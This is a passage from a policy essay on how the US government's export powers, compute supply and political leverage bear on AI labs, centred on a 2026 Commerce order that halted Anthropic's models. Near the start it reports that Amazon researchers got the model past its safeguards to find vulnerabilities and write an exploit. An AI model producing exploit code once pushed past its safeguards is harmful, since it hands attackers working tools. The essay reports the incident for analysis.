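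The concern involved Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers and also sells rival models. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that dozens of security executives also called the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

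Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked about the analysis, he referred them to another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026).

The controls ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The letter referred to "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances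 changed or the company broke its commitments, according to DW.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It did so even though it considered the blocked behavior routine defensive work and the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.

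If we count permission to sell as a resource, this fits the compliance prediction. Anthropic gave way to Commerce, which could stop its sales, and held out against the Pentagon, which could only stop buying. But the demands also differed. The Pentagon wanted the company to give up limits its founders cared about. Commerce issued a legal order about safeguards, and Anthropic already believed the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process. So the comparison probably overstates how much the kind of dependence mattered.

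Anthropic's tone also changed. On June 12 it said the order failed to meet its standard of a transparent and fair process, but by June 30 it was describing "a constructive resolution". Either fear of a second order or relief that the first was over could explain the change.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law normally covers things that leave the country, such as machines and source code. It also covers showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's export-control bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating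 remote use of cloud software as outside its control.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay argues that the reply is weak, because the rules exempt finished software from the provision on foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

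No court settled the question, so Commerce can use the same argument again. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal judge to cancel the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once access returned. The legal doubts did little to weaken the order while it lasted, because Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution or win an emergency ruling to avoid complying.

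### Anthropic's compute comes from private companies

Compute is the other resource a lab cannot do without, and the state is at most a minor supplier of it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a later, broader figure that covers purchases as well as leases, mostly for computing. Of that $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026.

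At its ceiling, the Pentagon contract would have brought in $100 million a year, enough to cover about half a day of those obligations, which Anthropic owes to companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI. In June, Anthropic promised some compute to the government.

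Anthropic owns little of the computing capacity it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion. Other companies borrow to build the capacity and rely on Anthropic's promise to pay. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of such debt, including about $35 billion for Google-designed chips.

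These fixed bills make permission to sell more important, because they would continue even if an order stopped most of Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the coming year's obligations. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could easily survive a short ban, but a long one would also threaten its access to compute.

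### Where the state enters the supply of compute

The government still has several ways to influence how much compute a lab gets, and most of them affect future growth more than existing data centers.

- **Chip export licenses.** A US lab needs no export license for chips in the United States, but it does need one, directly or through a partner, to build abroad. OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi relies on Nvidia chips, and in November 2025 Commerce allowed its Emirati partner, G42, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced ones.
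- **Permits.** States, counties and utilities handle most approvals for data centers and their power. President Trump's order of July 2025 on data center permitting sped up the federal part for projects that commit at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts. Cabinet secretaries can also designate other projects, which gives them some discretion over who benefits.
- **Federal land.** The same order told agencies to offer suitable land. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private data centers and power plants, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.
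- **Research programs.** In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. Labs gain access to government scientists and their problems, but this does not replace commercial capacity.

A lab that loses one of these favors can usually still build, but more slowly or somewhere else. The government would have more leverage if electricity became so scarce that only federal sites had enough. It may also gain leverage if labs build their own data centers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to do so, which would make it less dependent on cloud companies but require it to apply for more permits.

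The greater danger to a lab comes through its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with compute, all sell to the Pentagon. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from all three. If the courts had let it stand, the Pentagon could have taken away most of Anthropic's compute, even though it accounted for almost none of the company's revenue.

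### Chips from the Indian government

India offers a clearer example of a state that supplies compute to a lab whose products it also uses. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a large language model for Indian languages. It gave Sarvam six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, on the understanding that the company would build and deploy the model in India. A month earlier, the agency that runs Aadhaar, the national identity system, had agreed to use Sarvam's AI for voice services and fraud alerts on the agency's own servers.

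At $2 per chip per hour, six months of that capacity would have cost about $36 million, close to the $41 million Sarvam had announced raising from investors in 2023, so the startup could hardly have paid for it alone. The time limit also gives the government some power, because Sarvam has to keep officials satisfied if it wants more chips. But Sarvam ends up with something it can sell to others, as do the facial-recognition firms that get data from Chinese police.

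The scale is far smaller than that of a US frontier lab. The chips alone draw about 3 megawatts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes an agreement between Anthropic and Amazon for up to five gigawatts, which would be more than 800 times as much even if cooling and other equipment doubled the chips' draw. To make a leading lab dependent on public compute in this way, a government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars.

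### Political protection and the threat of losing it

A friendly government can also protect labs from other governments. American states have passed their own AI laws, and some federal politicians want to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed federal freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the labs still had to follow these laws unless a court or Congress intervened.

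This kind of protection is a poor tool for disciplining one company, because if Congress or a court removes a state law, it does so for every lab, including one that has quarreled with the president. The labs also disagreed about whether they wanted it. OpenAI asked for federal relief from state laws in March 2025, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the freeze, so Anthropic risked less than OpenAI would have by falling out with the administration.

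Officials can much more easily withhold fair treatment from one company. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). It also cites the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" (quoted in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026). Business Standard reported that the company also told investors that measures like the June export controls could happen again.

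Lawyers write the risk warnings in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so they tend to mention every risk. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that government contractors routinely warn about changes in policy. Anthropic's warnings are better evidence than usual because two of the events behind them had already happened that year.

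Nationalization is a more speculative risk, which Nolan lists among the prospectus's political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that Anthropic may have left out a worse version, in which the government takes control for far less than the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In Porcaro's simplest example, the government could take over a company with 100 million shares at $2 each for $200 million.

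The state's other powers could lower that price. A lab that cannot sell its best model is worth less, and its shareholders would receive less if a court based compensation on the market price. Courts often disregard a fall in value caused by the seizure itself, but they might not treat an earlier export order as part of the seizure. There is no sign that officials have planned this. The government would more likely use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do in February, to take control of the product without buying the company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities could help either side.

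### Which dependence gives the state the most power

Pfeffer and Salancik's three determinants give quite different results for revenue, compute and permission to sell.

| | Government revenue | Compute | Permission to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the lab | Small. At most 0.7 percent of Anthropic's run rate in February 2026 | Critical, since no model runs without it | Critical. One letter stopped two models worldwide |
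| The state's discretion | High. It can choose another supplier | Limited. It covers chips sent abroad, some permits and federal land | High in practice, though no court has tested it |
| Alternatives to the state | Many private customers | Several private suppliers, though switching is slow | None for a US company |
| The state's hold | Weak | Moderate and mostly indirect | Strong |

*The determinants applied to a US frontier lab that sells mainly to private customers.*

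The state's power to permit or block sales is by far its strongest, as the 18 days of export controls show. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45 percent higher than in the quarter before, so second-quarter revenue must have been about $11.6 billion, or $2.3 billion every 18 days. If the controls cost Anthropic just 5 percent of its sales during that time, it lost about $115 million, more than the Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. The actual loss is not public, and many customers may have used an older Claude model instead.

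Moving abroad would not help much. Anthropic would have to take its models with it, and officials could treat that as an export too.

This power is limited because using it also harms the state. Companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so switching them off hurt defenders as well as attackers. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to operators and defenders of US critical infrastructure before anyone else. By Emerson's reasoning, the more the government relies on a model, the harder it is for the government to ban it, though it could still ban a model it did not need.

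### Ordinary regulation or dependence

This could be seen as just regulation. Drug companies need approval before they can sell a drug, and we do not usually say the regulator has captured them. The government also had a plausible reason to act, since an outside company had reported a flaw in a powerful model. All of Anthropic's publicly reported commitments concerned security. Commerce did not ask Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's contract terms, and it lifted the controls within three weeks.

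The objection is right that needing a license does not by itself give officials much power to make other demands. That power depends on how far officials can decide for themselves whether to grant the license. A regulator that must approve everyone who meets published criteria is in much the same position as Jaquette's electric company, which cannot refuse to sell.

Commerce officials had wide discretion in June. Kessler confirmed that Commerce's letter, unlike a license application, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In a separate letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked about things companies normally know before a regulator acts: what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against that standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

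Commerce then gained something it could not have required under the existing framework. President Trump's order of June 2 set up a voluntary system in which labs could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked at the hearing what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Before the hearing, on June 26, another developer had released new models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Labs may well have good reasons to cooperate with safety testing, but the testing is not really voluntary once refusing can lead to a private letter and a worldwide ban.

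The June order is therefore regulation that also creates dependence. The evidence shows that officials had the discretion to make unrelated demands, but not that they made any. One test would be to compare how Commerce treats different labs over several years. If it restricts models from labs that have quarreled with the administration but not equally capable models from other labs, security is a poor explanation for the restrictions.

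### When the buyer also issues the licenses

An ordinary supplier can limit the cost of offending a customer by having other customers. This fails if the offended customer can also restrict sales to everyone else. Suppose a lab is considering whether to refuse a contract worth $100 million a year, and refusing would raise the chance of a later ban on its other sales by 3 percentage points. If the ban would cost $5 billion, the added risk costs $150 million on average, more than the contract pays in a year. The lab then has a reason to comply even though nobody has threatened a ban.

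This pressure can work even if officials do not coordinate. Two days after the export order came out, Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. His comment is not evidence that the Pentagon asked for the order, and Commerce had its own grounds. But a lab's leaders, customers and lenders cannot see why an agency acted, so they have to allow for the possibility that one department is punishing the lab for offending another.

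When one government has several kinds of power over a lab, compliance also becomes less useful, because an agency that accepts the lab's concession cannot promise that other agencies will leave it alone. Anthropic had shared its earlier Mythos model with officials and let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and it still received the June letter. If labs come to believe that agencies cannot make this promise, they may decide that concessions protect them too little to be worth making.

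Courts are the most obvious check, and Judge Lin's rulings in the Pentagon case show that they can act within weeks. They are a weaker check on export controls because Congress exempted these decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency. A company has to argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution. Anthropic did not sue over the June order. A company negotiating for a license has good reason not to sue, which may leave such cases to customers like Legion, whose suits end once the ban ends.

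Members of Congress from both parties asked questions, but Congress can also write the rules. In June it was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority over the use of controlled technology through the cloud. That would remove the labs' best legal argument against the next letter. But Congress could attach conditions that the June order lacked, such as published criteria, approval by several departments and a deadline for a decision.
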